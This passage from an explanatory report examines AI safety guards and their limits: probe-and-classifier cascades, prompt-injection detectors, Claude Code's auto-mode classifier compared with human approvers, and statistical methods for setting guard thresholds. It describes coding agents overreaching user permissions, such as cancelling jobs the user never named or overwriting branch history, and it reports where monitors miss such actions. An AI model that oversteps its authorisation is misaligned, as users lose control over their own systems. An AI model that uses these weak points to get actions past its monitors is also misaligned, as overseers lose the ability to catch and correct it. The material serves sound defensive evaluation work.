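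Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar system at Anthropic, designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores each exchange as the model writes its reply, and any exchange that scores above a threshold goes to a language model trained for this task. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the language model a weight of 0.45. The probe never blocks an exchange by itself, so the design has no upper threshold above which an exchange is blocked without review.

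Weighting the two scores limits both the damage from a bad review and the benefit of a good one. Pona and colleagues point out that a simple average halves any change in the probability of the correct label.

The table compares the system with three earlier ones. An exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt, whereas the oldest system judged them separately. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

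| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

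The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. The company ran it on real traffic for a month, recording its verdicts without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system would have refused 0.05%, so it cleared more than 99% of the escalated exchanges. If it had refused every exchange the probe escalated, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

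These results are good evidence that cascades save computation. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the differences between one, two and five vulnerabilities are too small to rank the last three systems. The last system also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it. The refusal rate combines correct refusals with wrong blocks, and the number of misses in real traffic is unknown.

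### The eBay experiment

Lan and colleagues at eBay got a much worse result with prompt-injection detectors. They tested three guards, the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 and Jev, on 47,611 inputs, 88.2% of them attacks. They deferred each guard's most uncertain inputs to the reviewer, GPT-5.5, and continued down the ranking until the whole system missed no more than 1% of attacks.

All three guards had to defer over 91.8% of inputs to achieve this, and the systems wrongly blocked 41% to 46% of the harmless inputs. With the larger Prompt Guard 2, a decision took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 0.04 seconds for the guard alone.

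Lan and colleagues report a cost of 1.387 per input for the larger Prompt Guard 2, using the same costs as the running example. Their published rates reproduce it:

| Source of cost | Calculation | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 88.2% attacks × 0.998% missed × 100 | 0.880 |
| Wrong blocks | 11.8% harmless × 40.55% blocked × 1 | 0.048 |
| Reviews | 91.89% deferred × 0.5 | 0.459 |
| Total | | 1.387 |

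Blocking every input would give an average loss of only 0.118 per input, because it would miss no attacks, need no reviews and wrongly block only the 11.8% of inputs that are harmless. The system with a guard and a reviewer has nearly 12 times that loss. Even if a perfect reviewer decided every input, the average loss would be 0.5. An input drawn at random has an 88% chance of being an attack, which is far above the upper limit, so blocking it gives the lowest expected loss unless the guard provides strong evidence that it is harmless.

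This comparison shows that 1.387 is a poor result for that mixture of inputs. It isn't evidence that operators should block everything, or that deferral would do worse than blocking in ordinary use. Lan and colleagues warn against applying their cost figures to real traffic.

If one input in a thousand were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, allowing everything would give an average loss of 0.1 per input, while the deferring system's wrong blocks alone would add up to about 0.4. If 2% were attacks, the system's loss would be roughly 0.6 to 0.9, depending on how many harmless inputs it deferred, compared with 0.98 for blocking everything and 2 for allowing everything. The system would therefore beat both simple policies at some attack rates, although a better-placed band might beat it.

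The attack-heavy mixture also explains most of the 91.9% deferral rate. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 39,119 of the 41,981 attacks. If the software used that threshold for its automatic decisions, it had to defer at least 38,700 of the missed attacks to reach the target. Those are 81.3% of all inputs, so no method of choosing what to defer could have achieved a lower rate. Deferring inputs at random to a perfect reviewer would have required a rate of 98.9%. The guard's uncertainty was therefore better than chance at finding its errors, but far from perfect.

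Even in ordinary traffic, with few attacks, the same limits would send about a third or more of all inputs to review. On its own, the guard wrongly blocked 10.0% of harmless inputs at a threshold of 0.5, but the whole system wrongly blocked 40.6%. The reviewer must have blocked most of the additional inputs, so the software had deferred at least 30% of the harmless inputs.

### Why the results differ

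The difference is partly due to the targets. Lan and colleagues required the system to miss no more than 1% of attacks, while Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of several error rates. In the Gemini study, the chosen probe and Flash each missed more than 2% of the attacks in all five sets. A cascade of the two would probably have needed a very different band to meet eBay's 1% target.

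The reviewers also used very different thresholds. Flash wrongly blocked 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and missed 6% to 21% of attacks, depending on the test set. The eBay team set GPT-5.5's threshold at only 0.053, which explains its 98.6% wrong-block rate in the calibration sample. Consulting such a reviewer gives almost the same result as blocking automatically, so by the formula for when a band exists, it would be worthwhile only if a review cost less than about 0.014.

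GPT-5.5 would have been more useful with a different threshold. At 0.5, it missed 17.1% of the attacks in the full test and wrongly blocked 13.0% of the harmless inputs. With the running costs, those rates give a band of guard probabilities from about 0.008 to 0.021. To find the inputs in this narrow band, the guard would need accurate probabilities near zero, and Prompt Guard 2's confident misses make that accuracy unlikely.

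Anthropic's cascade benefits because attacks are rare in real traffic. Almost everything the probe escalates is harmless, so the reviewer mainly has to clear it, and the share escalated depends mostly on how the probe scores ordinary conversations. In the eBay test, by contrast, the reviewer had to catch tens of thousands of attacks the guard had missed.

Finally, the guards were prepared differently. The two probes were trained on examples of the harm they would later detect, although Kramár and colleagues tested theirs on unfamiliar versions of it. The eBay team used ready-made detectors, most of which missed the attacks, and adjusted only the scale of the Prompt Guard scores.

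The judging experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much the share of inputs handed on can vary with the type of input, even when the models stay the same. On the 1,610 pairs where the cascade beat GPT-6, it handed 31% to GPT-6. On two new sets of questions, where Jev was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the cascade handed on 74%, using limits chosen for those questions. There it matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly and still saved a quarter of the fee.

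## Handing hard inputs to a person

Software can also hand an input to a person, who may still decide it wrongly. For a coding agent, that person is usually its user. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, describes software that decides easy legal cases and sends the others to a lawyer. Saka reports that the software catches 96.3% of the errors it would otherwise have made, but an error counts as caught once the case goes to the lawyer, whatever the lawyer then decides.

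Claude Code has moved decisions in the opposite direction, from a person to a guard. It used to ask users before running commands or changing files, and they approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic was concerned about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It introduced auto mode, in which a guard reviews actions instead, and in August 2026 made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan. Comparing this guard with the people it replaced directly tests the fourth premise, that the reviewer does better than the guard.

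### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. The first tier consists of tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions that match a user's own narrow permission rules. The second tier is edits to files inside the project, which users can inspect and undo through version control. Actions in both tiers run unchecked. The classifier decides the third tier, which is everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

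The classifier is a language model that works as a two-stage cascade. Stage 1 gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, stage 2 rereads the same text, without any new information, and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. But if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Even so, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overreach when it saw the explanations and outputs.

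When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the run. Only blocks trigger this fallback, so it gives the user no chance to stop an action the classifier wrongly allows.

### What the second stage gives up

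Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The middle column is imprecise. If 17% means 9 of the 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over several runs. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had stopped some of them.

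For every 10,000 ordinary calls, stage 1 flags about 850 harmless ones. Stage 2 clears about 810 of those, but it also clears some of the overreach that stage 1 flagged. If a person who never erred decided all of stage 1's flags instead, the miss rate would stay at 6.6% and nothing would be wrongly blocked, but that person would have to review about 850 calls for every 10,000 ordinary ones.

Including running costs, those reviews cost 425 and save 40 in wrong blocks. They also save about 10 for each case of overreach. Replacing stage 2 with this person is therefore worthwhile only if more than about 39 in 10,000 ordinary calls, or one in 260, involve overreach.

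Even then, the software could get the same miss rate without a person by blocking everything that stage 1 flags. The person would only save 850 harmless calls from being blocked, which is hardly worth 850 interruptions when a wrong block usually leads to one retry. But blocking every flagged call would soon trigger the fallback. At a wrong-block rate of 8.5%, a session reaches 20 wrong blocks after about 235 calls on average, compared with 5,000 calls at 0.4%.

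A person should be better placed than the classifier to catch the errors that remain. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as standing permission. The user could settle such questions, but only if they notice what they are being asked.

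### A test with 1,053 people

In the study that accompanied the change of default, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding session in a specially built environment where nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

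The testers' catch rate was 13.6% and the guard's was 89%. Anthropic also reports that the guard blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected 6 that the guard allowed. These two counts and the totals can be used to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Guard blocked | Guard allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
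| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 116 commands that the guard allowed matter most for deferral. Testers caught 5.2% of these, compared with 14.6% of the commands the guard blocked. If their errors had been unrelated to the guard's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of 6. So the commands that fooled the guard were also harder for people. If testers had checked everything the guard allowed, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

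The testers also did worse in longer sessions, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the guard's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, although people who approve prompts quickly may also get through more of them. Fatigue can't account for most of the misses, since testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

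We can put these people into the formula for a reviewer who errs. Their miss rate m is 0.864. Their wrong-block rate b is unknown, but real users reject 3% of permission prompts, which gives a rough figure of 0.03. A deferral band then exists only if

C_R < (1 − 0.864 − 0.03) × 100/101 ≈ 0.105.

The loss from a review must therefore be less than about a tenth of the loss from a wrong block. If it were 0.05 of that loss, the software should defer inputs only when the probability of harm is between about 0.006 and 0.011. With the 5% catch rate seen after 50 prompts, the loss from a review would have to be less than about a fiftieth of the loss from a wrong block.

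Based on the same figures, if the average tester replaced stage 2, they would approve 86.4% of the overreach that stage 1 flagged. The overall miss rate would be 87%, compared with 17% for the two stages. To match stage 2, a person would have to catch about 89% of the dangerous actions that stage 1 flagged.

### Were these the right people?

Anthropic sells the product and published the study to justify a change to it. The study doesn't report how often the testers or the guard wrongly blocked commands in this experiment, which matters because a guard that blocked every command would have had a 100% catch rate. The earlier wrong-block rate of 0.4% on ordinary calls makes it unlikely that the guard did better by blocking nearly everything, but that figure comes from different traffic and an earlier version.

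Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how readily the safety systems flag each kind of session.

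A more serious objection is that the testers didn't own the code. People whose own files are at risk may read more carefully than people paid to finish a session in a test environment. We can't tell from the tester study whether they do, but surveys and incident reports give some reason to doubt that ownership is enough to make people read carefully.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the risk had not made them careful about every prompt. The results are self-reported, the researchers didn't intend the sample to be representative, and approving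 some routine actions quickly can be sensible.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and finds that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. Some reports fall into both groups. Reports like these can't show how often review works, because nobody files one when a user stops a bad command.

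Anthropic's usage figures suggest that many users were already letting actions run without review, so for them the alternative to auto mode was often no reviewer at all. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. They may think harder about a plan, which describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language and arrives when they are deciding what they want. But people also reject safe plans because they would prefer a different approach. And if only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who cared only about danger would reject 0.1% of actions. A low rejection rate is therefore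 weak evidence of inattention, and the planted commands are much better evidence.

Testers may also differ widely in how carefully they review commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so a catch rate of 13.6% could mean that everyone catches about one in seven, or that one tester in seven is careful and the rest approve everything. In the second case, an operator who could choose careful reviewers would catch a much larger share of dangerous commands. Anthropic described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

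### When people see only the flagged actions

The testers approved or rejected an unfiltered stream of requests, whereas deferral sends people only the hard ones. Perhaps the testers would do better if a guard had already removed the routine requests.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested something close to this with people who don't work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group of 34 approved or rejected every action. Another group of 44 saw only the ten that a language model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach.

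| | Every action | Flagged actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Necessary actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |

The people who saw fewer prompts blocked 5.7 points less overreach, but with groups this small, the difference may be chance. They spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but a higher share of their prompts involved questionable actions, which probably take longer to judge.

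Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. For flagged actions, m is 0.46. All the blocked necessary actions were among the three that the model had flagged, so b is about 0.11. Under the formula, a band is then possible if a review is less than about 0.42 times as bad as a wrong block. This limit is four times the one for the testers.

Several differences could explain this. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and named the recipient or amount. Seven of the 18 actions were also overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could have more than 50 prompts. People who rarely find anything wrong may stop looking. Neither study varied the share of bad actions while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell from them how much this matters.

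Dangerous actions can still be rare among those a filter flags. Suppose there are 10 cases of overreach for every 10,000 ordinary calls. A person who reviewed everything stage 1 of auto mode flags would see 850 harmless actions and about 9 dangerous ones, so only about one prompt in 90 would be worth rejecting. The full pipeline blocks about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones, so about one in six of its blocks is correct. A person who reviewed those blocks would have much more reason to stay alert, but could only undo wrong blocks and would not see the dangerous actions the pipeline misses.

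Yan's participants may also have approved some overreach because they wanted it. More than 80% in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which went beyond the task but did little harm. Excluding that action, the shares blocked rise to 68% and 60%. Because a user's consent can authorise an action, these approvals weren't obviously errors.

A third group in the experiment gives some reason to think that approvals don't always reflect a considered wish. These 35 people first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and later approved two-thirds of the overreach that reached them in a prompt. In 56 cases, the prompt was for an action the participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never take, and participants approved it in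 24 of them. Overall, this group blocked less overreach than either of the others, even though "ask" looked like the cautious middle option.

### Requests that leave the permission unclear

Most of auto mode's remaining misses concern consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests auto mode on requests where it is hard to tell what the user has agreed to. Its 128 prompts cover four tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts vary in how exactly they name the target, how many targets they could cover and how much damage a mistake would do. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds other people's jobs with similar names. The ticket, owner and environment named in the request determine which targets the agent may touch.

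The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these affected a target that the user hadn't authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0%. The tiers are part of the reason, because the classifier doesn't check edits to project files. The agent made 93 such edits, and 51 of them were unauthorised. On the 160 actions that the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

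The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it saw and 32% of the authorised ones, so over the whole set a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. The results differed between jobs, however. When the agent cancelled computing jobs, auto mode blocked 47% of the unauthorised actions and 11% of the authorised ones, showing a real ability to tell them apart. When the agent restarted services, auto mode blocked one of four unauthorised actions and 13 of 40 authorised ones.

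Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, which is less common in ordinary work. A language model judged whether each action was authorised, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. The results are also specific to the spring 2026 version of the classifier. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. On invented attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, this and other changes reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

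This benchmark has no human reviewers, although it contains the inputs on which a person should have the greatest advantage over a model. A user who knows which job belongs to ticket 4812 can catch the error just by seeing the wrong number in the prompt. The tester study used commands that were dangerous whatever the user wanted, and a model can recognise those without knowing anything about the user. The 13.6% may therefore understate how well people would do on questions about their own intentions, but nobody has measured that in Claude Code.

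### How many reviews a person can do

Yan's participants took 8 to 12 seconds per decision. At that rate, the 850 reviews that stage 1 creates for every 10,000 ordinary calls would take a reviewer two to three hours. Judging a shell command may well take longer than judging a plain description of an errand.

Sending more inputs to a person can let more harm through if each review also makes the next one worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this using its 125 labelled agent actions. The simulated reviewer makes no errors up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional review, until it catches only a fifth of the dangerous actions.

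| Reviews before fatigue | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, the safest policy lets the guard allow about a third of the actions on its own, including some dangerous ones, so that the reviewer is less tired when the rest arrive. This follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which isn't based on measurements of people. The assumption that fresh reviewers catch 100% is especially generous, since Anthropic's testers caught about 17% at the start of a session.

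The testers' figures can produce the same effect. Suppose there are 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous and evenly spread, and a guard places 9 of the dangerous ones among the 20 it rates riskiest. A tester who reviews only those 20, with a catch rate of 17%, stops about 1.5 dangerous actions on average. A tester who reviews all 100, with a catch rate of 17% on the first 50 and 5% on the rest, stops about 1.1, so the extra 80 reviews make the outcome slightly worse. This assumes that the prompts cause the decline in catch rate and that the guard ranks the actions well. The second assumption fails if the guard gives its worst misses the lowest risk scores.

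### What might make reviewers more accurate

Paying attention doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the relevant fact. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make". In one project, this deletes files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because a file in that project defines "clean" differently. Anyone who sees only the command has to give the same answer in both projects and will be wrong in one of them.

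The Caper system runs a command in an isolated copy of the project and records what happens. An approver then reads a short report of the effects, such as which files the command deleted and whether it read any passwords. If the approver rejects the command, the system restores the earlier state. The evaluation covered 102 tasks in which a tool concealed something destructive and 102 matching tasks with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems, and Caper blocked a command in 1.0% of the harmless tasks. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm but not the number of wrongly blocked commands, so the improvement came from observing what the command did.

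The approver in these tests was a language model. A person should also find a list of deleted files easier to judge than a line of code, but might approve the list just as automatically. Restoring a copy can't recall a message that has already left the computer, so Caper disables network access while it tests a command.

Showing reviewers how uncertain the classifier is has had mixed results. One way to do it is with a prediction set, which lists every label the classifier can't rule out. Saka cites one paper that warns against expecting people to make better decisions when they see a prediction set, and another that found an improvement. Prediction sets lose most of their value when the guard has only two labels. If the guard can't decide on an input, the set would contain both "harmful" and "harmless", so the reviewer would learn nothing new from it.

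People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users let more actions run automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Those users choose when to pay attention instead of responding to each approval prompt. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time, so it is a poor safeguard against a single command that causes damage immediately.

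## Setting the boundary from data, and what the guarantee covers

When a guard's scores aren't true probabilities, an operator can still use labelled examples to set the deferral band's lower limit. The operator runs the guard on attacks that weren't used in its training and chooses the highest limit that keeps the miss rate under a target, such as 1%. Statisticians call these examples a calibration set, even when the scores don't match observed frequencies.

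### A limit that holds on average

A limit that lets through exactly 1% of the calibration attacks will usually do slightly worse on new ones, because the operator chose it to fit those examples. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, correct for this. Applied to a guard with n calibration attacks and a target α, their rule has three steps:

1. For each possible limit, count the calibration attacks that score below it. Call this number k.
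2. Add one imaginary miss, which makes the miss rate (k + 1)/(n + 1).
3. Choose the highest limit at which this rate is at most α.

The general rule, for any loss between 0 and B, is

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set at setting λ. A miss has a loss of 1 and a caught attack has a loss of 0, so B is 1, R̂ is k/n and the left side becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1).

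The rule keeps the expected miss rate on the next attack at or below α. The proof assumes that this attack and the n calibration attacks are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, so the next attack could equally well be any of the n + 1. Someone who could see all n + 1 attacks would choose the highest limit that lets through at most a share α of them, and the next attack would get through with a probability of at most α. The operator can't see the next attack, so the rule counts it as a miss. The resulting limit is never higher than the one based on all n + 1 attacks, and lowering a limit never lets more attacks through.

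If no calibration attack scores below the limit, the rule requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.01, so the operator needs at least 99 attacks. With 98, the operator can satisfy the rule only by allowing nothing automatically.

The proof depends on the loss never rising as the setting becomes more cautious. Selective risk lacks this property, because deferring more inputs can remove correct decisions faster than errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can then fail almost completely. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces this condition with a requirement that the chosen setting be stable when one example is left out. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) relaxes it for a finite list of settings, but requires a calibration set that is large relative to the list.

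The theorem also requires the most cautious setting to meet the target on every input. If that setting defers every input to a reviewer, the reviewer must never miss an attack. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, so deferring more inputs to them couldn't bring a system's miss rate down to 1%. With such reviewers, the 1% target covers only the attacks that software allows automatically.

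### Confidence in one particular limit

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the expectation is over the calibration data as well as the next input, but an operator has only one calibration set. Suppose it contains 99 attacks and the operator sets the limit at the lowest score among them. Over many such sets, the true miss rate averages 1%, but it is above 1% for about 37% of the sets and above 3% for about 5%.

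High-probability methods instead keep the true miss rate below α for all but a small share δ of calibration sets. They use an upper confidence bound, the highest miss rate still plausible given the results. If the true miss rate is 1%, the chance of no misses in n attacks is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so an operator needs 299 attacks without a miss to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%.

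| Misses in the calibration set | Attacks needed for 1% on average | Attacks needed for 1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 | 199 | 473 |
| 2 | 299 | 628 |

These figures apply when the operator moves a single limit up or down. Other choices, such as different instructions for a language model that acts as the guard, have no natural order from lenient to strict. *Learn then Test* (2021) handles these by separately testing the hypothesis that each candidate's risk exceeds the target. The operator keeps only the candidates for which the operator can reject that hypothesis. Pona and colleagues used this procedure to keep their cascade within its review budget.

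Testing many candidates makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, the operator needs 597 attacks without a miss instead of 299.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use the same correction to control selective risk in question answering. They fix a list of thresholds in advance and compute an upper bound on the error rate at each one. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the target, they choose the one that accepts the most answers. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure reports that the target is unattainable with that model and uncertainty score.

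### Nine misses in 52

The same arithmetic shows how much a published miss rate can reveal. Auto mode's 17% miss rate on real overreach is consistent with 9 misses in 52 cases. An exact 95% interval, known as a Clopper–Pearson interval, has these ends:

- The lower end is the true rate at which 9 or more misses would have a 2.5% chance. This is 8.2%.
- The upper end is the true rate at which 9 or fewer misses would have a 2.5% chance. This is 30.3%.

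The true rate could therefore be about half the published figure or nearly twice it. Another guard with a true miss rate of 10% or 28% might be no better or worse than this one. Narrowing the interval to about two percentage points on either side would take roughly 1,400 cases.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Someone had noticed the overreach in all 52 cases. If unnoticed overreach is also harder for a classifier to detect, the true rate could lie above the whole interval.

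### Guards and monitors with calibrated limits

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, apply these methods to guards that answer only "block" or "allow". Such a guard has no score to compare with a limit, so they vary the language model's prompt instead of the limit. Their simpler method generates 20 candidate prompts and uses separate labelled attacks to compute an upper bound on each one's miss rate. It then picks the prompt that blocks the fewest harmless inputs among those whose bound is within the target.

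A second method, CRISP, uses the bounds to write better prompts as it goes. Repeatedly checking prompts against the same attacks would normally invalidate the guarantee, so CRISP limits how much information about those attacks reaches the prompt search.

The table gives CRISP's results on new test data with GPT-5.4-mini as the guard. The targets apply with 90% confidence. Deepset, unlike BIPIA, contains attacks typed directly as prompts.

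| Target miss rate | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: harmless blocked | Deepset: attacks missed | Deepset: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 0% |

Every certified prompt met its target. Jawad and colleagues then made 50 new splits of BIPIA, using the older GPT-4o-mini as the guard. All 49 prompts certified at 20% met that target, as did all 50 certified at 30%. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the allowed rates, so the method probably blocked more harmless inputs than it needed to. At the 10% target, CRISP with GPT-4o-mini blocked 42% of harmless BIPIA inputs. The simpler method could not certify any prompt in 4 of 12 settings.

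None of these targets is close to 1%. Deepset had only 149 attacks for certification, so with 20 candidates, even a prompt that missed no attacks would have an upper bound of 3.5% on its miss rate.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrate a monitor that scores a language model's output as it appears and raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold. Most of their experiments limit false alarms, and both the average rule and the high-probability rule stayed within the limits.

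The share of bad outputs the monitor caught depended on the score it used. On maths problems, with false alarms limited to about 30%, it caught over 90% of wrong solutions when a specialised model supplied the score, and about half when the score came from the generating model's own word probabilities. With Llama Guard's scores, it caught fewer than 80% of the harmful replies in conversations where people had tried to provoke them. All these monitors met their false-alarm limits, but those limits don't restrict how many bad outputs a monitor can miss.

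Schirmer and colleagues tested a limit on misses only for maths. The limit held, but strict targets caused many false alarms.

### When the average hides a group

A guard can meet a 1% miss-rate target while missing every attack of one kind. If 10 of 1,000 attacks are hijacks and the guard misses only those 10, its miss rate is 1%. Large differences between kinds of attack are realistic, since miss rates in Biswas's frozen-threshold study ranged from 1% to 97%.

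Abstention can widen such gaps, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues explain in a Stanford AI Lab post about their 2021 paper, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Some of their classifiers relied on misleading clues. One was meant to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, but it used the drains that doctors insert to treat the condition as a clue, so it did badly on patients who had the fluid but no drain yet.

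When the classifiers abstained on their least confident predictions, average accuracy on the remaining inputs rose on all five datasets. But in a hair-colour task, accuracy fell for the group on which the classifier did worst. In three other tasks, including detecting toxic comments, the worst group's accuracy rose by at most 10 points before so few inputs remained that the results became noisy.

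Jones and colleagues show that, for many distributions of confidence, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if it was at least 50% before any abstention, and lowers it otherwise.

Suppose a guard misses 70 of 100 hijacks and is confident about 60 of those misses. It catches the other 30 but is confident about only 10. If software defers the 30 uncertain decisions to a reviewer, the guard decides the remaining 70 and gets 10 right, so its accuracy on the hijacks it decides falls from 30% to 14%. A perfect reviewer would still catch the 10 deferred hijacks that the guard would have missed, but a reviewer who errs could undo that gain, because the guard would have caught the other 20.

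Jones and colleagues found that the most promising remedy is to train the classifier to be about equally accurate on every group before letting it abstain. This requires knowing the groups in advance and labelling the training examples by group.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group of questions. They tested models that could decline to answer multiple-choice questions. With one threshold for all questions, the error rate exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of groups changed.

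Their method arranges the groups in a tree, such as subject and then difficulty, and divides δ among all the groups. On one benchmark, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a second benchmark, one of these two models declined every question and the other still slightly exceeded the limit.

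A guard would need many more labelled attacks for such a guarantee. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% on every one of five kinds of attack, an operator needs 459 attacks of each kind without a miss, or 2,295 in total, compared with 299 for a single 1% limit.

Separate thresholds also require software that can identify each input's group. Software can tell an email from a web page, but it needs the guard to tell a hijack from a harmless document. When software can't identify the groups, the operator can calculate a threshold for each and apply the lowest to every input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that choosing the most cautious setting controls all the risks on average. But this approach sends more harmless inputs to review, and it doesn't protect against kinds of attack that nobody listed.

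### When the inputs change

All these guarantees assume that future attacks resemble those in the calibration set. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) improves on the original rule but keeps this assumption.

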